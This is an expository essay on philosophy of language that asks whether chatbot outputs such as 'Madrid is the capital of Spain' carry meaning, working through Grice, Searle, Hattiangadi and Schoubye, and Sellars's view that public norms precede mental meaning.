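# Meaning without a mind: intentionality, norms of correctness and the outputs of language models

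## What it is for a symbol to be about something and to be right or wrong

A user asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Spain?" and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026) open *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* with this exchange. They credit it to Cappelen and Dever, whose *Going Whole Hog* (2025) defends the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Most users would take the output as a true statement about a city, but many philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that it is about anything. Their reasons come largely from a dispute, older than chatbots, over what makes any symbol about something and what makes it right or wrong. Some philosophers hold that a symbol is about something only because a mind lends it meaning, while others hold that public standards for using the symbol make it about something, without any prior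 mental meaning.

### Aboutness and error

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses it as "aboutness" and ascribes it to both thoughts and words, so a thought about a piano has it, and so does talk about cigars. The term misleads English speakers because it sounds like "intention". An intention, such as to visit Madrid, is only one of many mental states that are about something. A belief that Madrid is hot in August also has intentionality, even if nobody formed it on purpose. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* says the image behind it is of the mind as a bow that can point its arrows at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental states have intentionality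 and nothing else does.

Aboutness is an unusual relation because, as Brentano saw, the thinker has to exist but the thing thought about need not. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never lived. A theory that explains aboutness by some physical link between a symbol and its object therefore also has to explain how "Atlantis" can be about a place that doesn't exist and so can't be linked to the word.

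Symbols can also be wrong. Smoke means fire in the sense that Paul Grice called natural meaning, which holds only when there is a fire. But the word "fire" still means fire when someone shouts it in a building where nothing is burning, which is why the shout is a false alarm and not mere noise. Similarly, "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" can be false only because it is about Barcelona and Spain. Any account of aboutness has to allow for such errors, and accounts based on reliable correlation, like that between a fuel gauge's needle and the fuel in the tank, have trouble doing so.

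The *standard of correctness* for a use of a symbol is whatever determines whether that use is right or wrong. For a plain statement of geography, the obvious standard is truth. Such standards are *normative*, meaning they concern what is correct, permitted or owed rather than what merely happens. If a million people typed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the statement would still be false.

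An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that whether a list is wrong depends on what it is used for as well as on the words in it. A shopper carries a list through a store, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the shopper's bag. The two lists might match word for word. If both include "butter" but there is none in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake but the shopper's list stands, while the detective's list is wrong and the detective should correct it.

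### Borrowed meaning and its source

Sentences are a problem for Brentano's claim because they are about things, including things that do not exist, but are not states of mind. One influential reply, given by John Searle and others, is that a sentence has only *derived intentionality*: it is about something only because someone uses or interprets it that way. A street map of Madrid is about Madrid because people draw it and read it as a map, while a coffee stain of the same shape would be about nothing. A thing or a community has *original intentionality* if its aboutness does not come from another interpreter. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that the intentionality of human minds is itself a product of natural selection.

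The definition of original intentionality leaves open what sort of thing can have it. Searle attributes it to minds. But if a community's practice of using signs and correcting one another's use could make the signs about something without relying on earlier mental meaning, then the practice would have original intentionality, and individual minds might get some of their content from it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether a practice can do this.

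This is a dispute in *metasemantics*, the study of what makes an expression have the meaning it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates how this differs from semantics with an anthropologist who studies a distant community's table manners. Describing the manners corresponds to semantics, while explaining what it is about the community that puts those manners in force, rather than others, corresponds to metasemantics. In David Kaplan's example, it is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow in Pig Latin, but the reason it does is a matter of history or sociology. The semantics of the Madrid sentence is easy, at least in outline, since the sentence is true if Madrid is the capital of Spain and false if not. It is harder to say what gives those letters that truth condition, and whether they still have it when a machine produces them.

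Thoughts and words may get their content in different ways, so more than one metasemantic theory could be correct. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how linguistic items do. He argues that a language model could fail every test set by theories of mental content and still produce meaningful outputs.

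Linguistic meaning has a further division. *Conventional meaning* is what a sentence means in a community's language, whatever the speaker has in mind. *Speaker meaning* is what a speaker means by an utterance on one occasion. Suppose a resident of South Bend, Indiana, is asked about the weather there and replies, "South Bend is not exactly Hawaii." The sentence conventionally means that South Bend and Hawaii are not the same place, which is trivial, but the speaker means that South Bend's weather is much worse than Hawaii's. Grice took speaker meaning to be more basic and explained it by the speaker's intentions.

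### Four questions about the Madrid sentence

People who ask whether a chatbot's reply "really means anything" may be asking any of four things.

1. Is the output a sentence of English, or only a string of characters that looks like one?
2. If it is a sentence, does it have its conventional meaning here, so that it is true if Madrid is the capital of Spain?
3. Does the model itself mean anything by it?
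4. Is the model answerable for it?

Stone and Stojnić take up the first two questions and expressly set the third aside. The third is about *meaning for the system*, which depends on the producing system's own states or standing and not only on how its users read it. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* similarly reserves one kind of intentionality for states that are correct or incorrect "for the system itself". Something is *answerable*, in the sense of the fourth question, if it can owe reasons for a claim, lose the right to it and take it back. Being open to other people's judgment is not enough, since a doctor can judge that a thermometer is wrong even though a thermometer can't owe anyone reasons for its reading.

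Three familiar cases show that the answers to these questions can differ. The first is a parrot trained to squawk "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The parrot cannot give reasons for the claim or withdraw it, and Grindrod treats it as settled that such a bird has not used the sentence meaningfully. He groups it with Hilary Putnam's ant, which crawls across a beach and happens to trace the shape of an English sentence. It is harder to say whether the parrot has produced English at all. It copied the sounds from an English speaker, whereas the ant did not copy its line from anyone. But for Stone and Stojnić the right sounds are not enough, since a gust of wind might make a noise like "Spain" without uttering a word. On their view, a speaker produces a word by selecting it from a stored vocabulary whose entries trace back, through other speakers, to the word's first coining. A parrot probably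 has no such vocabulary.

When a loudspeaker plays a recording of "The train to Madrid leaves from platform four", the sentence has its conventional English meaning, and a passenger who misses the train because the recording was false has a fair complaint against the railway. The loudspeaker means nothing by the words and cannot be held responsible for them, so whatever meaning they have is derived. Nobody needs to have had the particular listener in mind, either. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and get automatic messages from a bank. "Samuel" in a given message refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. A form that one of them once filled in, together with the general intentions of programmers and bank staff, is enough to fix the reference.

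In a slip of the tongue, a speaker has one thing in mind but utters a meaningful sentence with a different content. Stone and Stojnić imagine a speaker who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae and instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." What the speaker meant was about cats and was true, but the English sentence they uttered is false. In a quiz they would lose the point, even if everyone present could tell what had happened. The speaker is also fully answerable for the remark and can take it back at once.

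Views on the Madrid reply differ because it resembles each of these cases in some way. Cappelen and Dever, as Stone and Stojnić quote them, answer yes to at least the first three questions, holding that ChatGPT makes assertions and that mental states lie behind them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answer no to the second, because they think that a sentence has a meaning on an occasion only if the right intentions accompany it, and that models have none. Stone and Stojnić answer yes to the first two without supposing that the model has a mind. Much of the apparent disagreement about chatbots is between people answering different questions on the list, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye really do disagree with Stone and Stojnić about the second.

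### How a language model produces the sentence

A large language model is a network with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the network represents each token by a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Older systems gave each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" had the same one in a passage about rivers as in a passage about money. Current models recompute each vector using information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in the two passages. The main stage of training uses huge quantities of ordinary text, which nobody has labelled with meanings. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an optimization procedure then adjusts the settings to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers afterwards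 tune the model on human preferences. People rate sample outputs, developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

When the user asks about Spain, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The software may also have added instructions or retrieved documents to the user's question. *Talking About Large Language Models (2022)* distinguishes the model from this larger system, which people call a chatbot, and describes the bare model's only task as predicting how a fragment of text might continue. That description of the task is accurate, but it does not follow that the model is insensitive to meaning. Grindrod resists that inference because vectors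 produced by this kind of training have also proved the best available tool for many other tasks that depend on what words mean, such as translation and distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word.

This way of producing text makes it harder to say who could be giving the Madrid sentence its meaning. Older programs that write bank letters or weather reports put given data into words because engineers designed them to, so, as Stone and Stojnić observe, the output gets its meaning from the design. No engineer decided that a chatbot should express the fact about Madrid in those words, or at all. The meaning might instead come from the people who wrote the training text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name "bibliotechnism" for the idea that models, like photocopiers and printing presses, pass on content without creating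 any. They argue that even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from human originals. But they think the idea faces a problem when a model coins a new name and uses it to refer to something, since no earlier writer used that name.

### Where meaning might come from

Philosophers have offered four main answers to the question of what gives a symbol its meaning. Searle and Grice hold that words are about things because of the thoughts and intentions of the people who use them. For Robert Brandom, meaning comes from public norms, the standards by which a community treats some uses of an expression as correct and others as mistakes. Ruth Millikan holds that a sign's content depends on its function, the job for which natural selection, or some comparable process, has kept signs of that kind in use. Donald Davidson and Dennett, in rather different ways, hold that a speaker's words or a system's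 states have whatever content they are given by the interpretation that makes best sense of the speaker or system as a whole.

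## The view that symbols borrow their meaning from minds

Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who revived Brentano's idea for English-speaking readers, stated this view in letters to his colleague Wilfrid Sellars, which they published in 1958. Chisholm wrote that thoughts and sentences are both about things, but that sentences depend on thoughts for this. Rosenthal's *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (2025) quotes him as writing that thoughts "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", whereas without thoughts nothing would be about anything. On his view, if the noise "Hund" occurred in a world without people, it would not mean dog. Chisholm allowed that people without a language would have much cruder thoughts, but he held that those thoughts would still be about things.

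The obvious reason the German word "Pferd" is about horses is that German speakers use it to express thoughts about horses. Nobody, however, reads those thoughts and gives them a meaning. Something must have meaning without an interpreter, because if every interpreter's states got their meaning from another interpreter, nothing would ever be about anything. Infants and animals also seem to want and expect things for which they have no words, which suggests that the chain of interpreters ends in thought. But the regress alone proves only that something has original intentionality, meaning that doesn't come from an interpreter. It doesn't rule out that a community's practice has it rather than individual minds.

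Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, asked whether to start with what John believes about horses and use it to explain what he says and what his words designate, or to start with what words designate and use that to explain belief. He proposed to choose whichever order gives the simpler system of concepts. He complained that starting with words makes the tie between the German word "Pferd" and horses a fact that cannot be explained further. His own account starts with believers who can attribute properties to themselves. Suppose a man believes that the woman across the street is married. On Chisholm's analysis, he attributes to himself the property of living opposite exactly one person, who is married. His belief is about her because she is in fact the one person he lives opposite, and he needs neither a name for her nor a sentence in his head.

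Chisholm left "attributing", "considering" and "endeavoring" undefined, so he showed how words could get their aboutness from thoughts but did not explain how thoughts get theirs. Sellars agreed that thoughts cause speech but argued that people form the concept of a thought by modelling it on speech.

### What a speaker has to intend

If words are about things because they express thoughts, it matters what someone has to do to express one. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) explained this in three stages, each correcting a fault in the one before.

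Grice began with the idea that someone means something by an action if they intend it to make an audience believe something. But a murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene, so that the detective will suspect its owner, hasn't told the detective anything. Grice therefore added that the person must also intend the audience to recognize this intention. Even this isn't enough. When Herod has the head of John the Baptist brought to Salome on a platter, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. Yet he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, because the head would have convinced her whatever he intended.

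The missing element is that the audience's recognition has to do some of the work. In the final version, which the teaching notes *Grice on Meaning* break into its parts, a speaker who means that *p* must have three intentions:

1. that the audience should believe that *p*;
2. that the audience should recognize the speaker's intention that they believe it;
3. that the audience should come to believe that *p* by means of recognizing that intention.

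Grice illustrated the last clause with two ways of informing a husband that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph of the pair would persuade the husband even if he found it by accident. A drawing would persuade him only if he thought the artist was trying to tell him something. The artist therefore means something by the drawing in a way that the person who hands over the photograph does not.

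To meet these conditions with its reply about Madrid, a chatbot would have to want the user to believe something, want the user to recognize that it wants this, and want that recognition to be the user's reason for believing it. People who doubt that a chatbot wants anything will conclude that it means nothing by the sentence. The conditions are demanding even for people. A student who writes "Madrid" in a geography exam means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but can't hope to make the examiner believe this, because the examiner already knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the 1957 paper as only the beginning of a theory that Grice elaborated in later work.

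The analysis also covers only speaker meaning. Grice tentatively suggested that what a sentence means in general depends on what people in general intend to bring about by using it. If so, an English sentence gets its meaning from the intentions of English speakers in general, not necessarily from those of whoever or whatever produced it on a given occasion. A philosopher could accept everything in *Meaning*, deny that the chatbot means anything, and still hold that its output is a true English sentence.

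### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that a system can produce the right symbols without understanding them. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in more characters, and he looks up their shapes in the book to find which shapes to pass back. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are stories and questions about those stories, and the ones he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does in running a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

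Searle applied the point to artifacts in general. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and he thought they say this because tools serve human purposes and people extend their own intentionality to them. On this account, any aboutness a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it, question it and read its answers. The chatbot's sentence about Madrid would then have derived intentionality, as a street map does. Rosenthal quotes a stronger claim from Searle's later work, that philosophers must define what speakers mean entirely in terms of mental states that are not themselves linguistic.

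The argument changes little when applied to a language model, even though nobody wrote a rulebook for one. A person with enough time and paper could do by hand the arithmetic that turns a question about Spain into the word "Madrid", without learning that the numbers had anything to do with Spain.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and stacks of paper might. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that the man's failure to understand shows nothing about the other set. This seems right, since people can be ignorant of much that goes on in their own brains. But it gives no positive reason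 to believe that anything in the room understands, and the thought experiment puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something does. Searle thought that adding cameras and limbs would not help, because to the man inside, a camera's signal is just more uninterpreted symbols.

Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He claimed that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that following a program is not such a power. He left it to future biology to identify those powers, so his argument gives no test for whether a particular computer lacks them. The argument also does not show that the Chinese sentences lack meaning. The slips that leave the room are answers in Chinese, and the story works only because readers take them as answers.

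### Conscious experience as the source

Some more recent philosophers hold that conscious experience is what separates original from derived intentionality. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002) that what an experience is like for the person who has it can be enough to give it content. Suppose someone sees a picture hanging crooked on a wall, and a brain in a vat has exactly the same experiences but has never been near a picture or a wall. Horgan and Tienson hold that the brain too seems to see a crooked picture and can believe, falsely, that there is one. The person and the brain have the same experience but quite different causal links to their surroundings, so the experience must supply the content they share. Horgan and Tienson add that thoughts about a particular person, or about a substance such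 as water, also need links to the outside world.

People who hold this view disagree about mental states that are not conscious. A sleeping geographer, for example, presumably still believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), gives such states a derived content, which is whatever an ideal, conscious interpreter would take them to be about. Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), identifies original intentionality with conscious experience and so denies that the geographer's sleeping belief has it.

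If a language model is not conscious, nothing inside it has original intentionality on any of these views, however good its answers are. On Kriegel's account, its states might still have derived content if an ideal interpreter would find content in them, as with a person's unconscious beliefs. If a model were conscious, this objection to its meaning something would no longer apply, although its experiences might be about something other than what its sentences are about. The view therefore requires us to answer a question about consciousness before we can answer the one about meaning, and the question about consciousness is at least as hard.

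Unconscious thinking also raises a difficulty for the view. Rosenthal points out that the solution to a nagging problem sometimes comes to a person out of the blue, so unconscious thinking must have led to it. It is hard to deny that this thinking was about the problem. Kriegel can say that it was about the problem in the derived sense, but then derived content is good enough for solving problems, and calling a model's content derived is a less serious objection than it first appeared.

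### From ambiguity to meaninglessness

Grice's and Searle's accounts and the consciousness-based theories are all compatible with the sentence on the user's screen having its ordinary English meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it lacks that meaning, on the grounds that literal meaning requires certain intentions and language models cannot plausibly have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. A speaker called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees the mammal, but everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her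 differently. They add that if Sita could not tell which kind of bat it was, it would be odd for her to use the sentence. They allow one exception, which is that she can report that someone else said a bat was stuck in the window without knowing which kind the person meant, because she defers to that person's intention.

Pronouns raise the same difficulty. Most readers of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" will assume that Maya is wearing the glasses. If they know that Sita is shortsighted and needs her red glasses to see that far, they will probably switch to Sita. One woman might also be wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can determine what the sentence literally means. They treat "Malik is quite tall" similarly. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, so the sentence is true if the speaker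 is comparing him with boys of his age and false if the comparison is with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention decides which conventions apply to every expression, not only to words with several dictionary meanings. Expressions, on their account, are sounds or marks with no meaning of their own, and there are infinitely many possible languages in which the same marks would mean different things. Conventions select among these languages, but they are arbitrary and vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canada and may concern the back of a car in Britain, so even a competent speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than the other. But speakers can't choose any conventions they like. Sita can't use "boot" to mean the back of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect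 them to understand her. To say anything, she needs beliefs about what her words mean in the language, an intention to express something, and beliefs about how others are likely to take it.

These cases do not show that a symbol needs an intention to have any meaning. Sita's intention can settle whether "bat" means the mammal or the cricket bat only because the word already has both meanings in English, whatever she is thinking. Those meanings may well depend on the intentions of many past and present speakers. The argument needs the further claim that the producer of each sentence must also have an intention that connects the sentence to those speakers. In the "boot" case, an intention does make that connection, but for a different kind of producer something else might, such as the history by which it came to use the word. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in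 a model's training text come with their reference because people have a history of using them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who borrows a word's reference from others must at least intend to use it as they do.

The story of Sita's mistake has a similar limit. Her intention determines what her sentence means, despite the evidence available to her listeners, but the story does not show what happens when there is no intention. Perhaps the surrounding conversation then determines the meaning. Either way, a sentence that could mean two things is not meaningless. If there is no bat of any kind in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on both readings, and we can say so without knowing which is right. The ambiguity cases directly show, at most, that some outputs would have no single determinate meaning.

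### Whether a model could have implicit intentions

Few speakers think about conventions when they talk, and a child can use words well without the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which people need not be able to put into words. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in her having a system of concepts that match the expressions she understands and reflect what each expression contributes to the truth of a sentence. Because she knows both meanings of "bat", she has two concepts for it. Her implicit intention to talk about the mammal consists in the fact that a thought containing her mammal concept explains why she spoke.

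This is much less than Grice's three intentions, so it is easier to accept that every meaningful sentence needs an intention. It is also harder to deny that models have such intentions. The dispute now depends on whether a model has internal states that distinguish meanings and explain its outputs, which researchers can partly test.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their denial. Software splits text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and often not units of meaning. A tokenizer trained on English, for example, will probably have an entry for "ee" but not for "aa". Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also process images, proteins and brain scans, and the numbers they process don't identify the kind of data. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens go together.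 A New Yorker who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers the neighbourhood, the university and the F train, whereas a model has stored only facts about sequences of tokens. Finally, the choice of each token is partly random, so asking the same question twice can produce inconsistent answers.

Some of these reasons would count against people as well. Most individual letters and speech sounds have no meaning either, but readers and listeners put words together from them. Similar neurons handle sight, hearing and balance, and none is labelled with its function. We can't tell what a trained network does with its pieces just from the fact that they start out meaningless, or that its architecture suits many jobs. Randomness seems to be a more serious difference, because if Sita hesitates over her wording, her options all express the same belief. But when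 one answer has nearly all the probability, as "Madrid" presumably does here, the random choice will hardly ever affect what the sentence is about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the most specific reason, which is testable. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket, so nothing inside the model could make an output mean one rather than the other. This is true of the *input embedding*, the vector that the network first looks up for each token (a word or part of a word). But later layers recompute the vectors from the surrounding tokens, and after the first few layers "bat" near "cave" has a different vector from "bat" near "wicket". The network computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's vectors.

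Emily Reif, Ann Yuan and colleagues measured how well such vectors separate word senses in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). BERT is an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. The researchers ran BERT on sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and averaged the vectors for each sense. They then labelled each word in new sentences with the sense whose average was nearest to the word's vector. This simple method scored 71.1 on a standard test, compared with 64.8 for always guessing a word's most common sense. Vectors from later layers worked better than those from earlier ones. The margin looks small partly because the test uses very fine distinctions, on which human labellers often disagree. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2021), Daniel Loureiro and colleagues tested BERT on twenty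 nouns with clearly separate senses, such as "crane", "seal" and "spring", and it scored above 90 per cent. The two senses of "bat" are at least as distinct as the senses of those nouns.

These results refute the claim that a model has nothing inside it to distinguish one "bat" from the other, but they do not establish that it has intentions. BERT uses the words on both sides of "bat", while a chatbot produces text from left to right, so the state that leads it to output "bat" can draw only on earlier words. After a question about flying mammals, that state very likely already favours the mammal sense, but the studies of BERT did not test this. Reading a sense off a vector also shows only that the vector contains the information. To show that this information has the same role as Sita's thought, researchers would have to change that part of the vector and see whether the model's later text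 about bats changes with it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye fall back on the claim that any set of vectors is open to infinitely many interpretations. Vectors that separate the senses of "bat" may track only two patterns of word use, with no connection to animals or sports equipment. But patterns of firing in Sita's brain are equally open to reinterpretation, and nobody concludes that she has no concepts. Something other than a further intention must give her mammal concept its content, or the regress that troubled Chisholm would return. Chisholm took the aboutness of thought as basic, and Horgan and Tienson would appeal to Sita's experience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye appeal to systematic correlation between inner units and the things they correspond to. Correlation comes in degrees, and a network can have some of it, especially now that many models train on images as well as text. Their denial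 that models have implicit attitudes is therefore weaker than it looks, unless they can say what a mind has, besides correlation, that a model lacks.

### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who thinks chatbot outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to the trail of Putnam's ant, this time imagining that the trail looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita could hardly help reading it, and would take it to be about a mammal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which came to mind. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers attribute through this pretence *ersatz meaning*.

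Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The user still has good reason to read it as the name of the animal, because on that reading the sentence is relevant to the question and likely to teach them something true. A user who took it to be about cricket bats would be choosing a worse reading, but would not have misunderstood the word, because on this view it had no meaning to misunderstand.

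Many people will find that last consequence hard to accept. The reader who thinks of cricket bats seems to have misunderstood the sentence, just as they would have if they had read it in an encyclopedia. It is also not obvious that users are pretending. Someone who thinks that chatbots have no minds can ask one for the capital of Spain and accept the answer without imagining a speaker, much as a traveller reads a departure board. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also concede that if outputs are not assertions, people cannot learn from them in the way they learn from testimony, and they leave open how people do learn from them. The ant comparison is also weak here. An ant's trail matches an English sentence by luck and would be no guide to whether bats can fly, whereas a chatbot's output is often a good guide to what is true, partly because it was trained on what people wrote.

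### "And" and the AND-gate

Some philosophers explain a word's meaning by its role in reasoning instead of its links to the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed in 2022 that a language model's words could get at least part of their meaning in this way, even if the model had never encountered the things they name. Logical words are the most promising examples, because words like "and" do not name anything. On this view, to mean *and* by a word is to be disposed to infer "*A* and *B*" from the separate claims *A* and *B*, and to infer either claim from "*A* and *B*".

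Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that these rules give the meaning of "and" and that a model's inputs and outputs conform to them. They still deny that the model's "and" means anything. The rules are templates that concern reasoning only if *A* and *B* stand for claims that can be true or false. An AND-gate, a simple electronic circuit, has the same structure. Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, but 1 and 0 might stand for high and low voltage, bright and dim, or anything else with two states.

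Nothing in a circuit determines whether high voltage stands for "true" or "false", but that choice affects what the circuit computes. Suppose a gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. If an engineer decides that high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If the engineer decides that it stands for "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

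A defender of conceptual roles can reply that this argument depends on the earlier argument about intentions. It shows that following the rules for "and" is not enough if the sentences joined by "and" are meaningless, but the only reason given for thinking they are meaningless is the argument about intentions. The defender can also reply that "and" in a language combines with "not", "if" and thousands of other words, which rules out many of the interpretations that a lone gate allows. This added structure is not a complete answer, though, because with enough effort someone can always find another set of things arranged in the same way.

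In a human language, the difference between asserting and denying prevents an interpreter from swapping "and" and "or". People assert what they take to be true and reject what they take to be false, and they object when someone asserts "*A* and *B*" and then denies *A*. An interpreter who exchanged "true" and "false" would have to describe all of them as asserting what they reject. A defender of conceptual roles who relies on this difference can no longer hold that a pattern inside one system is enough to fix meaning, and must also appeal to how speakers use sentences to make claims and challenge one another's.

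## The view that public norms come before mental meaning

Wilfrid Sellars held that an account of aboutness should begin with people making and challenging claims, and explain the aboutness of thought afterwards. Marras (2020) notes in *On Sellars’ Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity* that this reverses the order of the "classical tradition", which Chisholm defended. Sellars argued for his view in his letters to Chisholm and in his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. Tyler Burge called the essay "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilfrid Sellars*.

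### Jones's theory of thoughts

Sellars made his case with a story about imagined ancestors of ours who can talk about public things, such as rivers and weather, and can also discuss what someone's words mean and whether a statement is true. But they have no concept of a thought. They notice that people often behave intelligently without speaking. A hunter might see dark clouds and go back to camp in silence to cover the firewood. A genius called Jones explains this by proposing that inner episodes resembling speech lie behind intelligent behavior, whether or not anyone speaks. On this theory, the hunter had an inner episode with the same kind of content as the sentence "It's going to rain." Jones calls such episodes thoughts and teaches his neighbors to apply the theory to themselves. With practice, they learn to report their own thoughts without first observing their own behavior.

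Jones bases his idea of what a thought is about on what the matching sentence is about. Sellars compared this to the way scientists use models. A physics teacher may explain the pressure of a gas by having students picture tiny balls bouncing in a box. The students understand balls before they understand molecules, but molecules were exerting pressure long before anyone compared them to balls. Similarly, people could understand sentences before they understood thoughts, even if thoughts had been causing their sentences all along.

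Sellars accepted that thoughts exist and cause speech. Marras reports that he put the point in Aristotle's terms, saying that speech comes first in the order of conceiving, while thought comes first in the order of being. Tsuchiya points out in *Meaning and Intentionality* that Sellars, like Chisholm, also rejected reducing thinking to behavior. Rosenthal objects that thinking happens before speech and often without it. Sellars can agree, since Jones introduced thoughts partly to explain what people do in silence.

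But the story alone doesn't settle the dispute. Chisholm could accept that people learned to conceive of thoughts in this way and still insist that thoughts had been giving their sentences meaning all along. Sellars also needs an account of sentence meaning that doesn't rely on thoughts.

In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars argued that the statement that "Pferd" means horse classifies the word by its job, although it looks like a report of a relation between the word and some animals. It tells an English speaker that "Pferd" does in German what "horse" does in English. Someone who replaces a lost chess piece with a button and says "This button is a bishop" is classifying the button in much the same way. This gives Sellars an answer to Chisholm's complaint that starting with words makes the tie between "Pferd" and horses inexplicable. For Sellars, the tie consists in how German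 speakers use the word, which anyone can describe. Thoughts then count as being about horses because their role in thinking is similar to the word's role in speech.

### From world to word and from word to action

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars described three kinds of step that make up this use. A driver sees a traffic light change and says, "The light is red." This is what Sellars called a language-entry transition, from something in the world to a position in the language. She then infers, "I ought to stop," which is an intra-linguistic move, from one position in the language to another. Finally, she says, "I'll stop now," and stops, which is a language-departure transition, from a position in the language to an action.

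The steps from word to word explain why a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red has not made a claim about color. Its response may be as reliable as the driver's, but the parrot doesn't conclude that the thing is colored or treat "red" as ruling out "green". Sellars thought that many of the inferences that give a word its meaning go beyond formal logic. Someone who understands "rain" will infer from "It's raining" that the streets will be wet, though formal logic alone doesn't justify that step.

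One difficulty is that people make different inferences from the same sentence. A meteorologist infers far more from "It's raining" than a child does, and some people infer things that don't follow. If a word's meaning depended on all the inferences each person actually makes, hardly any two people would mean the same thing by it. Sellars therefore needs meaning to depend on the inferences that speakers *ought* to make, or at least may make, by the standards of their language. But he then has to explain those standards, and it would be circular to say that speakers have them in mind.

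### Two kinds of rule

Sellars saw that the most natural account of these standards leads to a regress. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules, and that obeying a rule requires understanding a statement of it. A child would then need a second language to understand the rules of the first, a third to understand the rules of the second, and so on, and so could never start. But if children merely fall into habits that happen to match the rules, it isn't clear that the rules have anything to do with what the children say.

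He thought there was a middle way, in which behavior occurs *because* it fits a pattern even though the creature has no idea of the pattern. He illustrated this with the dance that bees perform when they have found nectar. No bee has a plan of the dance in mind, but its turns fit the pattern because dances with that pattern led other bees to nectar and so helped bees that danced this way to survive.

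In a later essay, *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars applied this to people by distinguishing two kinds of rule. An *ought-to-do* concerns what someone should do in given circumstances, and it guides only people who can understand it. An *ought-to-be* concerns how things should be. One of his examples is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can't obey this rule, but the rule gives the owner a reason to repair the clock, so ought-to-be's about clocks lead to ought-to-do's for people. Giromini (2023) observes in *Deberes de ser* that philosophers now bring up ought-to-be's mostly when discussing language.

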